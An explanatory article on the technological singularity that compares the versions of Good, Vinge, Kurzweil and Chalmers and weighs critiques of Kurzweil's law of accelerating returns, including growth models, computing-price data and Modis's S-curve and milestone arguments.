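# Arguments That Machine Intelligence Will Never Match Humans, and the Dispute over Accelerating Returns

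## What the singularity claim says and where accelerating returns enter it

The technological singularity, usually called "the singularity", is a hypothetical break in human history that would be caused by machines more intelligent than people. In most versions, engineers first build a machine that does at least as well as people across the range of cognitive tasks. Researchers call this human-level machine intelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Machines then surpass the human level, take over the design of their own successors, and change the world faster than unaided people can follow. Mathematicians, computer scientists and novelists have proposed versions of the idea since the 1950s.

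Some critics of the singularity claim argue that no machine, or at least none of the kinds now in use, can match human intelligence. Others dispute "accelerating returns", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that the pace and products of technological evolution grow exponentially, with each doubling taking the same amount of time. These criticisms are less connected than they may seem, because "the singularity" refers to several claims with different premises. Showing that computer chips no longer improve at the old rate would seriously weaken one version but barely affect another.

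### The versions

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense comes from a conversation that Ulam (1958) recalled in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his friend and fellow mathematician. The conversation was about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people know them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity goes to infinity, as when a constant is divided by a number shrinking towards zero. Ulam describes the idea in one sentence, without arguing for it or mentioning thinking machines.

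The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

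Good (1962) had already described most of this. He imagined engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought they could probably build one with a baby's intelligence at many times the expense, and one with a baby Newton's for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, traces Good's idea of an intelligence explosion back to 1959 and quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting that machines, once they began to think, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers".

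Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced the term "singularity" for these ideas in a 1983 magazine article. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He began from the acceleration of technological progress, but he named the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as the cause of the coming change. He thought this intelligence could come from computers, from large networks that "wake up", from interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, or from biological improvement of the human brain. His version is distinctive in claiming that people cannot foresee what minds much better than their own will do, and so cannot predict the future beyond that point.

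Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, again defined the singularity in terms of technology as a whole, as "technological change so rapid and so profound that it represents a rupture" in history. In his account, each stage of evolution, biological and then technological, provides better methods for making the next, so progress compounds. The singularity is the nearly vertical part of the resulting curve, where the rate of growth looks infinite to people living now but, as he says explicitly, stays finite. Unlike Vinge, he thinks people can say meaningful things about life after the singularity, partly because he expects them to merge with their machines. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted human-level machine intelligence in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates.

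These accounts are less compatible than their shared name implies. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good). Their modest claims support one another: technological progress speeds up further progress, smarter minds will make the world stranger, and smarter minds can create still smarter ones. But their strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might predict the state of the world in 2099 by extending the historical curve of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. If Vinge is right, nobody can make that prediction, while if Good's strong claim is right, the prediction is too low because progress will speed up once the researchers are themselves machines.

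Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was already in the singularity, and described it as part of a single exponential with no decisive tipping point. The meaning of his statement depends on which definition of "singularity" is used. In Kurzweil's sense, it is a remark about where 2026 lies on a curve, but in Good's sense it would need evidence that machines are already producing machines that are better at designing machines, generation after generation.

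### Four steps

Under the differences lies a common sequence. Machines reach human level, they pass it, improvement begins to feed on itself, and history breaks. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument along these lines so that an opponent would have to say which premise is false. He uses three grades. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. (He assumes a single scale of intelligence, where the usual definition of AGI goes by tasks.) The premises are:

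1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage or a decision not to continue.

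Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. The second argument is weaker than it looks because, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected, any intelligent being will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, however rarely it succeeds elsewhere. Human existence is therefore little evidence of how hard it is to produce intelligence. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to 26 articles about his paper, Chalmers took the objection seriously enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

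The second premise assumes that engineers will probably be able to improve the method that first produces AI. They can improve a learning algorithm, for example, and train it for longer. Brain simulation is a difficult case because a more exact copy of a brain would not be more intelligent than the original, and Chalmers concedes that engineers would also need another method to go further.

The third premise is Good's loop stated as a mathematical induction. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount δ, and every system in the series can build a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, then enough repetitions lead to AI++. This works only if a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and identifies it as the most crucial one in the argument.

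The existence of AI++ does not by itself imply a break in history. Machines might keep getting better at programming without getting much better at science, war or politics. Chalmers therefore adds the condition that the self-amplifying capacity must correlate with capacities that matter to the world. He finds this plausible for the capacity to do science and less so for the capacity to be happy, and he leaves the extent of the correlation open.

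### Where accelerating returns come in

None of the three premises refers to the historical pace of technology. The simulation argument assumes that neuroscience and computing keep improving for a century or more, but not that the improvement speeds up. Good's own argument assumes even less, only that people build a machine that is better at design than they are, and that this machine then builds one better at design than itself.

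Kurzweil's argument depends much more on acceleration. To predict that machines will reach human level in 2029, he needs a curve of progress regular enough to extrapolate and steep enough to reach that level by then. If the curve flattens, he loses both the date and the singularity as he defines it, which is a stretch of that same curve. Vinge's dependence on acceleration falls between the two. He based his thirty-year forecast largely on the steady progress of computer hardware, but his claim that superhuman minds would be unpredictable doesn't depend on when they arrive.

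Past predictions show that the singularity claim can be separated from the argument from accelerating returns. Chalmers notes that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and that Yudkowsky, in 1996, expected a singularity by 2021. Yudkowsky later disowned both his estimate and the reasoning from hardware trends behind it, but he continued to defend the intelligence explosion. Chalmers also thought hardware was a poor guide, because he saw finding the right algorithms as the bottleneck. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he still thought the singularity hypothesis should be taken very seriously.

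The argument involves two different accelerations. The first is a pattern in the history of technology so far, produced by human researchers, and the second is a predicted acceleration once machines do the research. Good's explosion depends on the second and could follow a long period of slow, steady or even decelerating progress. Evidence about the first, such as the price of computing over the twentieth century, therefore bears only indirectly on whether the explosion will happen.

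One version of the singularity claim does depend on accelerating returns. In the "speed explosion", which Chalmers credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers. Once the designers run on those computers, those two years of work take less and less time in the outside world. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to four years. This version requires the hardware trend to continue, measured in the designers' time, so showing that it cannot would refute this version.

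### What counts as acceleration

A single equation covers most of the growth patterns in the dispute. Let x be the level of technology or of machine intelligence, and dx/dt the amount it gains per year:

dx/dt = k·x^r

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r measures how strongly the current level, x, feeds back into further gains. At r = 0 there is no feedback, and x rises in a straight line. For r between 0 and 1, x grows faster as it rises, but less than proportionally, so its percentage growth rate falls. At r = 1 the percentage rate is constant, which is exponential growth. Above 1 the percentage rate itself rises, and x in the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, which is hyperbolic growth.

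Suppose x starts at 1 and k is 0.693 a year (the natural logarithm of 2, rounded), so x doubles every year in the exponential case. When r is not 1, the solution is x = [1 + (1 − r)·k·t]^(1/(1 − r)), with t in years.

| r | Percentage growth rate | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 2.8 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 | about 20 |
| 1 | constant | 2 | 4 | 7 | 1,024 |
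| 1.5 | rises | 2.3 | 10.6 | about 1,100 | no value: infinite at about 2.9 years |

Even the weakest feedback in the table multiplies x by twenty in a decade, so a critic who shows that r is below 1 has not shown that growth will stagnate. An observer could also learn very little about r from the first year, when x reaches 1.95 with r = 0.9 and 2.05 with r = 1.1. After ten years, x is about 190 with r = 0.9 and more than 130,000 with r = 1.1.

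The speed explosion corresponds to r = 2, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Kurzweil claims that the exponential rate for computing is itself growing exponentially. This growth is faster than r = 1 but eventually slower than any fixed r above 1, and it never becomes infinite at a finite date, which fits his insistence that the rates stay finite.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that whether exponential growth counts as "accelerating" depends on the measure, since the yearly gain gets bigger while the percentage gain stays the same. Exponential growth can also be slow. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and twenty years with a doubling every two years. Thorstad notes that most writers on the intelligence explosion have in mind growth steeper than exponential. In one model by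 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

No real quantity reaches infinity, so a hyperbolic formula that describes a period of growth well must still fail before its final date. Thorstad gives the example of a well-known 1960 model that fitted hyperbolic growth to world population and arrived at an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations projection of 2019 has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. The equation above has no upper limit, so it cannot describe growth that levels off. The standard model for such growth is the logistic curve, or S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then slows as it nears a limit. Knowing that a limit exists settles little without knowing where it is. Chalmers accepts that physics limits both speed and intelligence, but sees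 little reason to think that the human brain is near either limit.

The choice of x also raises a problem, because intelligence, unlike computations per dollar, has no natural unit. The logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows linearly, so the same machines could show r = 1 on one scale and r = 0 on another. Chalmers admits that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails, and he has to restrict himself to measures that match what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent". He answers critics who doubt that intelligence is a single thing by saying that programming ability would do instead, provided that better programmers can write still better programmers and that other abilities rise along with programming ability.

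### What the critics deny

The most sweeping objection is that no machine could ever reach human level. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961, from Gödel's theorem in logic, that human minds are more sophisticated than any machine. Someone who believes that a non-physical mind steers the brain might reach the same conclusion for a different reason. If these critics are right, the first step fails however much progress accelerates. Thorstad groups Lucas with writers who deny that human-level machines will arrive "any time soon", which understates Lucas's claim that they are impossible.

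Some routes to a singularity do not require a human-level machine. Vinge's biological route is one, and Chalmers thinks enhanced brains could begin an intelligence explosion, though probably only its first stage. He also notes that Good's loop could in principle start below human level, with a system that is poor at most things but able to improve itself. A proof that machines will always lack some human ability would therefore rule out the loop only if designing machines requires that ability.

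Other critics deny that a machine could match human intelligence by computation, or by learning from data. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain exploits quantum processes that no step-by-step procedure can reproduce. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that human thought does not consist in following rules over symbols. Chalmers replies that both positions allow the brain to be a mechanism of some kind, and that people might build other mechanisms that work the same way. A still narrower argument is that learning human-level intelligence from data is intractable, meaning that it would need more computing than any realistic machine could supply. This would rule out the method that today's leading systems rely on, but not simulated brains or untried designs. It could still seriously weaken the case for a singularity in practice, because forecasts drawn from the progress of present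 systems would lose their basis, and there is no trend from which to forecast machines that nobody knows how to build.

John Searle objects that a program could behave like a person who understands without understanding anything. People often cite this objection alongside these denials, but it doesn't belong with them, because it contradicts none of the steps as long as they concern what machines can do. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour for this reason, and remarks that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

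A milder position is that human-level machines are possible but far off. Igor Aleksander, a computer scientist among Chalmers's commentators, inferred this from the state of AI at the time. This objection challenges Kurzweil's date of 2029 and Vinge's thirty-year forecast, but not Good's mechanism. Chalmers answers that a wide gap between present systems and human ability casts doubt on forecasts of years, perhaps of decades, but hardly any on a forecast of centuries. The answer is fair, but a singularity some time in the next few hundred years is much less urgent than the one Kurzweil made famous.

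Finally, some critics grant human-level machines but deny that acceleration would follow. The computer scientist Drew McDermott argued that a series of improvements, each much smaller than the last, can go on forever and still approach a limit. Thorstad concedes for the sake of argument that machines may come near human intelligence, and disputes only that their intelligence would then keep growing exponentially or hyperbolically through several orders of magnitude. If he is right, machines may still surpass humans, but without the explosion or the sudden break that Good's mechanism was supposed to produce. A slower break remains possible. Chalmers points out that greater speed and numbers could produce much of the effect without any further gain in intelligence, and imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years.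 Thorstad does not rule out all large effects. He distinguishes the hypothesis he rejects from weaker economic claims, which he describes as highly contentious but deserving of serious consideration.

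## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the objection from S-curves

In his 2001 essay on the law of accelerating returns, Kurzweil offers a small mathematical model of why computing should improve exponentially and fits a curve to a century of data on calculating machines. As evidence that the same law governs every evolutionary process, he cites the shrinking intervals between major events in the history of life and technology. Some critics think this pattern reflects how people choose and plot events. Others think every exponential curve is the early part of an S-curve.

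### The derivation

The model tracks two quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, in calculations per second, and W is the world's accumulated knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge. He also assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power, since better computers help engineers learn how to build better ones:

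V = C₁·W

dW/dt = C₂·V

Together these give dW/dt = C₁·C₂·W, so knowledge grows exponentially, and computing power grows with it.

His data show doubling times getting shorter, however, and an ordinary exponential cannot reproduce that. He therefore adds N, the world's spending on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially too. Knowledge now grows in proportion to N·V, so its percentage growth rate is C₁·C₂·N, which itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil calls the result a double exponential. (The solution he prints is something else. It has the form (a^(bt))^(ct), which equals a^(bct²), and in that formula the growth rate rises only in a straight line. The curve he fits to the data does have the right form, so his dates don't depend on the slip.)

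Kurzweil's conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that computing power is proportional to knowledge (V = C₁·W). He considers this conservative, because innovations tend to multiply computing power rather than add to it. Yet if each unit of knowledge multiplied power by a fixed factor, computing power in the model would become infinite at a finite date, which he says will not happen. The assumption could also be too generous. If later discoveries help less than earlier ones, so that V grows only with the square root of W, computing power in the model rises in a straight line.

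Growing budgets can hide this kind of weakening. Under the square-root assumption, if spending grows by 20 percent a year, computing power per dollar eventually does too. This looks like steady exponential growth, but it becomes linear once the budget levels off. A century of exponential improvement is therefore compatible with diminishing returns to knowledge, if research effort kept growing.

Kurzweil's data on computing power per dollar begin around 1900, when mechanical calculators contributed little to the design of their successors. In *15 year anniversary of the book the Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2020) recalls that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Yet that measure was already growing exponentially, so something other than the feedback loop in his equation for knowledge must have driven the first half of the curve.

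### Computing per dollar and the dates

The data cover 49 well-known machines spanning five technologies: electromechanical calculators like those of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil found that calculations per second per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the latest of the five technologies. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and the broader trend to continue.

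He summarised the data in one formula:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives 0.00001 calculations per second in 1900 and about 2.5 billion in 2000. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000 and eleven months in 2023.

To turn this curve into dates, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In his 2006 exchange with a critic, he put the requirement between 10^14 and 10^16. He argued that even a large error in the estimate would move the dates by only a few years. This is right at one doubling a year, since a factor of 100 takes less than seven years, but not if the doublings slow down.

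Gains in calculations per dollar did slow down. Graphics processors now do most AI computing, and in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI examined 470 of them released between 2006 and 2021. Calculations per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, or about every two years for the processors common in machine-learning research. In 2024, Epoch put the improvement for AI chips at about 30 percent a year, which is a doubling every 2.6 years. Kurzweil's formula required a doubling time of less than a year by then.

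The level also fell short. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a newsletter essay, compares the forecast with Kurzweil's own updated data and finds that computing per $1,000 in 2023 was about a hundred times lower than predicted. The shortfall is similar for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card released in late 2022 for $1,599. It performs about 83 trillion standard-precision calculations per second, or 52 trillion per $1,000, which is almost 400 times below the brain estimate. Lower-precision arithmetic, which is good enough for most neural networks, makes the gap several times smaller.

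The table extends the line from that card at one doubling every two and a half years. The right-hand column illustrates how delays compound and is not a forecast.

| Kurzweil's threshold | His date | At a doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 2023 | about 2044 |
| One human brain for one cent | 2037 | about 2086 |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 2049 | about 2127 |

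Kurzweil's forecast for the largest machines was much more accurate. He expected supercomputers to match a brain by 2010, and the fastest one passed his threshold of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2013. Builders could make up for slow gains in computing power per dollar by spending more, and AI companies have since done so on a far greater scale. Of the two factors in his model, spending has come closer to his expectations than computing power per dollar.

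Kurzweil predicted human-level machines in 2029, and he called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for them. For the software, he preferred to copy the brain's design, using robots the size of blood cells that would scan it from inside by 2030. He also mentioned training large neural networks and letting them read the world's literature, which is much closer to what engineers did. The 2029 date might therefore turn out to be roughly right even though the price curve behind it was wrong.

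Kurzweil's predictions of human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045 have not failed, because neither date has arrived. In four polls from 2012 and 2013, the median respondent's date for even odds of human-level AI fell between 2040 and 2050. A compilation of newer surveys put it around 2040, which is still later than 2029. The 2045 prediction depends more heavily on the trend, because Kurzweil defined the singularity by a level of machine intelligence far above that of all human brains together. To reach that level by 2045, computing prices must fall much faster than they have for the past twenty years, or spending and better software must make up the difference.

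Kurzweil extends the law beyond computing to all technology, with examples such as DNA sequencing, data storage and wireless communication. In a discussion of *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suspected that technological progress apart from Moore's law and its consequences would look nothing like an exponential. The reply was that crop yields, power-plant efficiency and whole economies do show long exponential or logistic stretches. That is true but doesn't help Kurzweil much, since his singularity needs high and rising growth rates, and economic growth of 2 or 3 percent a year is neither high nor rising.

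### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil's 2005 book contains a chart of major events in biological and technological evolution. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples. The points lie close to a straight line descending towards the present, which seems to show one process accelerating for billions of years.

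Critics object that a log-log plot favours a straight line. Suppose someone picks four events, from about a million, 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 years ago. The intervals are 900,000, 90,000 and 9,000 years, and the points form a straight line whatever the events were. The scale also makes errors look small, because a date wrong by a factor of two hardly moves on a chart that spans ten powers of ten. But the axes alone can't create the pattern, since a list with one event per century would produce a flat row of points. Critics must therefore also explain why people choose fewer events from remote periods.

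The biologist PZ Myers gave part of the reason in 2009, when he complained that many of the early evolutionary events were arbitrary choices. The data behind the chart support his complaint, since they include the first orangutan and the split between humans and chimpanzees, which stand out only to someone tracing human ancestry. A history of life centred on beetles would have different milestones and intervals.

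The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber noticed that notable events appear to converge on the present century, but warned that memory could explain the pattern. People remember many recent events and few distant ones, so a list drawn from memory gets denser towards the present even if nothing has accelerated. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who collected most of the data in question, raises the same doubt about them. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he recalls a woman who told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether anyone would know what Facebook was in a thousand years, and conceded that fading memory by itself "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern".

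Kurzweil answered the charge of arbitrary selection by plotting events from 15 separate lists and showing that they fell along the same line. But according to Modis, only 12 of the 15 were independent. Modis added the dates to one list himself because it came without any, and another list consisted of his own guesses. He says that the 12 independent lists heavily biased both lists. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted for his class. Only one dated list, the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the twentieth century.

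Twelve independent lists would still be good evidence against a single author's whims, but not against a bias that all the authors share, such as fading memory. Modis merged 302 events from the lists into 28 milestones. Each of the eight tenfold intervals between 100 years and 10 billion years ago contains two to four of these milestones, usually three. This even spacing produces a straight line on a log-log chart. Real acceleration could cause the spacing, but so could historians who give each older period the same small number of entries, and the chart cannot distinguish between the two.

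Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, raised a different objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his website The Technium. The horizontal axis measures time back from the present, so the line heads towards "now" whenever somebody draws it. He imagined Benjamin Franklin making the chart in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was about to happen. Modis's list shows the same effect. With everything after 1800 removed, the last intervals are about 6,100, 2,500, 1,000, 900 and 320 years, which would have looked like acceleration towards the age of steam.

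Kevin Drum (2005), in *The Singularity*, a post for the *Washington Monthly*, had already noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the present. When he extended the line to the previous month, it implied inventions as important as the computer about once a week. Kurzweil replied by email that one cannot extend a log-log line this way, and that the chart showed only past acceleration. Forecasting requires an ordinary time axis and a reason to think the growth will not level off.

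He is right about the mathematics, but the concession takes away most of the chart's value. On a log-log chart, a line on which the interval is proportional to the time left before the present describes hyperbolic growth that reaches infinity where the chart ends. It doesn't support an exponential law, and the only date it gives is the date on which somebody drew the chart. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, an article in the *Journal of Big History*, takes the hyperbola seriously and finds the formula for the milestones very similar to the 1960 formula for world population. But it concludes that the date at which these formulas reach infinity more probably marks the moment when global evolution starts to slow down.

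Kelly's argument is weaker when he extends it to exponential curves in general. He is right that an exponential has the same shape everywhere, so every end point looks steep on an ordinary chart, but the curve can still cross a fixed threshold on a particular date. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, gives the example of the early Internet. Growth from 10,000 to 80,000 connected computers interested a few thousand scientists, while growth from 10 million to 80 million at the same percentage rate changed the world. If $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing in a certain year, that year is special regardless of the curve's shape. The case for a date therefore depends on the computing data and the estimate of the brain's computing capacity.

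### Exponentials and S-curves

Modis argues that no natural process grows exponentially for long. Under the usual law of growth, the rate is proportional both to what has already grown and to what is left to grow, which produces a logistic curve. Rabbits in a fenced field, for example, multiply quickly while grass is plentiful and more slowly as it runs short.

He also objects to the "knee" of the curve, the point where Kurzweil thinks an exponential starts to rise explosively. An exponential has no such point. It is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and on an ordinary scale the apparent knee moves when the chart's vertical scale changes. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the same criticism in 2006, and added that an exponential tendency in technology is not a law like the laws of physics. He did not rule out a singularity in the distant future, and since the release of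 ChatGPT he has expected dramatic change much sooner.

It is hard to tell an exponential from an S-curve. For example, both could start at 1 with the same early growth, even if the S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Exponential | S-curve | Gap | Growth left before the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.9% | about 100 times |
| 100 | 91 | 9% | about 11 times |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 2 times |
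| 10,000 | 909 | 91% | 1.1 times |

If the exponential doubles every year, it reaches 100 after less than seven years, and the S-curve is still only 9 percent below it. Computers of the same year can differ in price-performance by much more than that. About three years later, the S-curve is only half as high as the exponential. A good exponential fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that growth will continue, even for a few more doublings.

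The example is equally a problem for anyone who claims to know the ceiling from early data. If the ceiling were a million instead of 1,000, the first three rows would show almost no gap. Modis's own S-curve for world population has the same problem. It levels off at around 9 billion when fitted to twentieth-century data, but when fitted to the population since the time of Christ, its ceiling is almost 200 times higher, at 1,750 billion around the year 2700, with an uncertainty of 75 percent either way.

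Modis nevertheless tries to estimate how much growth remains. He reinterprets the knee as the point at which a growing process begins to affect society seriously. He argues that a process at less than 10 percent of its final level cannot do this, just as a seedling below a tenth of a tree's height may still be eaten by a rabbit. By the time an exponential is 15 percent above the corresponding S-curve, the S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling. He concludes from these figures and three historical cases (American oil, Moore's law and world population) that the ceiling is 7 to 14 times as high as the knee, which would be too little growth for a singularity.

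The history of computing contradicts the 10 percent rule. The Intel 8088, the processor of the first IBM personal computer in 1981, had 29,000 transistors, and the personal computer affected society. Apple's M3 Max chip of 2023 has 92 billion, about three million times as many. The 1981 count was therefore less than a thousandth of 1 percent of the final level, whatever that turns out to be.

Several of Modis's forecasts from 2012 can now be checked. He expected the number of transistors per processor to rise by a factor of at most eight before levelling off in the late 2020s. His latest reference point, an Intel chip, had 3.1 billion, which puts the ceiling at 25 billion, and the M3 Max has almost four times that. He reported that Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population, but it has since passed 90 percent. The same method worked better in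 the late 1980s, when alarming forecasts about AIDS were common. He predicted that the disease would level off at 2.3 percent of American deaths, and the data to 1995 agreed closely. In computing, he was generally too quick to find ceilings, but he was right that the price trend would stop accelerating.

### Modis's count of milestones

Modis also used the 28 milestones to make two competing forecasts. He assumed that all the milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The change each milestone brings is then inversely proportional to the time until the next one. An exponential fitted to these values put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with a new one every six days by 2022. A logistic fit put the next three in 2033, 2078 and 2146.

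In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis looked back after twenty years and found that none of the three milestones the exponential trend had predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. He thought the milestone due around 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

The missing milestones do refute the exponential Modis fitted. But that exponential is a function of the milestone's number, not of time, so the intervals between milestones shrink by a constant factor and the whole series ends at a finite date. Kurzweil had already rejected this extension of the chart. He claims that the rate of major change doubles every decade. If milestones were arriving in 1995 at a rate of one per 45 years, the interval between Modis's last two, the next ones would fall around 2015, 2024 and 2029. Kurzweil's claim therefore predicts far fewer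 milestones than the curve Modis tested.

Because of AI, Modis has since changed his list. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) uses a new set of 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to a cluster of AI, big data and social media, which he dates to 2023. That is ten years earlier than his logistic forecast and fourteen years later than the exponential one. Modis counts one milestone where Kurzweil's rule predicts two, which is evidence against the rule but not decisive, because Modis also decides what qualifies as a milestone.

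Modis now places the peak of change between the Internet and AI, and expects the next cluster, perhaps of bioengineering and quantum computing, around 2050. His evidence for a slowdown is that the intervals between clusters have stopped shrinking as fast as before. The last three are 46, 46 and 28 years. If he had dated AI to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the last interval would be 17 years and there would be little sign of a slowdown. He also defines the size of a change by the wait that follows it instead of measuring it independently, so a long wait after AI would make AI a small change, however much it had altered the world.

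In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) tries to give the peak a physical basis by proposing to define complexity as the rate at which entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, increases. If entropy follows an S-curve, complexity must rise and fall in a bell curve. But the bell shape follows from his definition, and he accepts that the relationship doesn't hold rigorously in all cases. The paper offers an analogy for a slowdown in technology but doesn't measure one.

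### New S-curves on top of old ones

Kurzweil agrees that each particular technology follows an S-curve, but argues that the overall trend consists of many such curves in succession. As one technology approaches its limit, the pressure to replace it grows, and a successor is usually already in use in some niche. Kurzweil points out that transistors had already found a market in portable radios when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes. By 2001 he had counted at least four such transitions in computing, and he expected the next to be from flat chips to three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

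One of Modis's best examples now supports Kurzweil, because an S-curve fitted to one technology was little help in predicting output from the next. Cumulative American oil production followed an S-curve closely for more than a century, and on such a curve yearly output can only decline after the midpoint. Output did decline from 1970, but hydraulic fracturing then opened up new deposits, and since 2018 yearly output has repeatedly exceeded the old record.

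Modis replies that successive S-curves add up to a larger S-curve, which he calls the envelope. The individual curves are long and tall near the middle of the envelope and become short and small towards the end. He derives from this a rule for estimating how close a technology is to exhaustion. By this rule, if new models replace old ones three times as often as they used to, the technology has used up about 87 percent of its potential.

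Kurzweil takes the same observation, that technologies replace one another ever faster, as proof of acceleration. Both accounts fit this observation, but the size of the improvements can decide between them, since Modis's requires each new technology to add less than the one before. So far this has not happened in computing, where integrated circuits alone have improved price-performance by far more than all their predecessors. Modis's rule also predicted poorly when he applied it to Microsoft Windows. He expected a decline towards the late 2020s, with ever shorter gaps between versions, but the gap between Windows 10 and Windows 11 was longer than the one after Windows XP, which he had taken as the peak.

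In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an appendix to a book, the historian Michael Bess objects to Kurzweil's claim that twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000 would next take fourteen years, and then seven. Bess continues the series and finds that it soon becomes absurd, but his objection is mistaken because a rate that doubles every decade does not halve the time at every step. It gives steps of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their total has no limit. If the times did halve, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Doubling every decade still gives an extravagant total for the twenty-first century of about 15,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000, close to Kurzweil's figure of 20,000.

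Whether growth could continue that long depends on its resources. Kurzweil admits that a species in a new habitat, such as rabbits in Australia, multiplies only until food and space run out. He calls the resources of technological evolution "relatively unbounded", because each stage supplies better tools for the next, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying new options. He also calculates that computing will not approach the physical limits of matter and energy in this century. Even if he is right, room for improvement doesn't guarantee that engineers will find the next technology when they need it, or that it will offer as much for its cost as the last. The four past transitions are also a small sample from which to infer a law.

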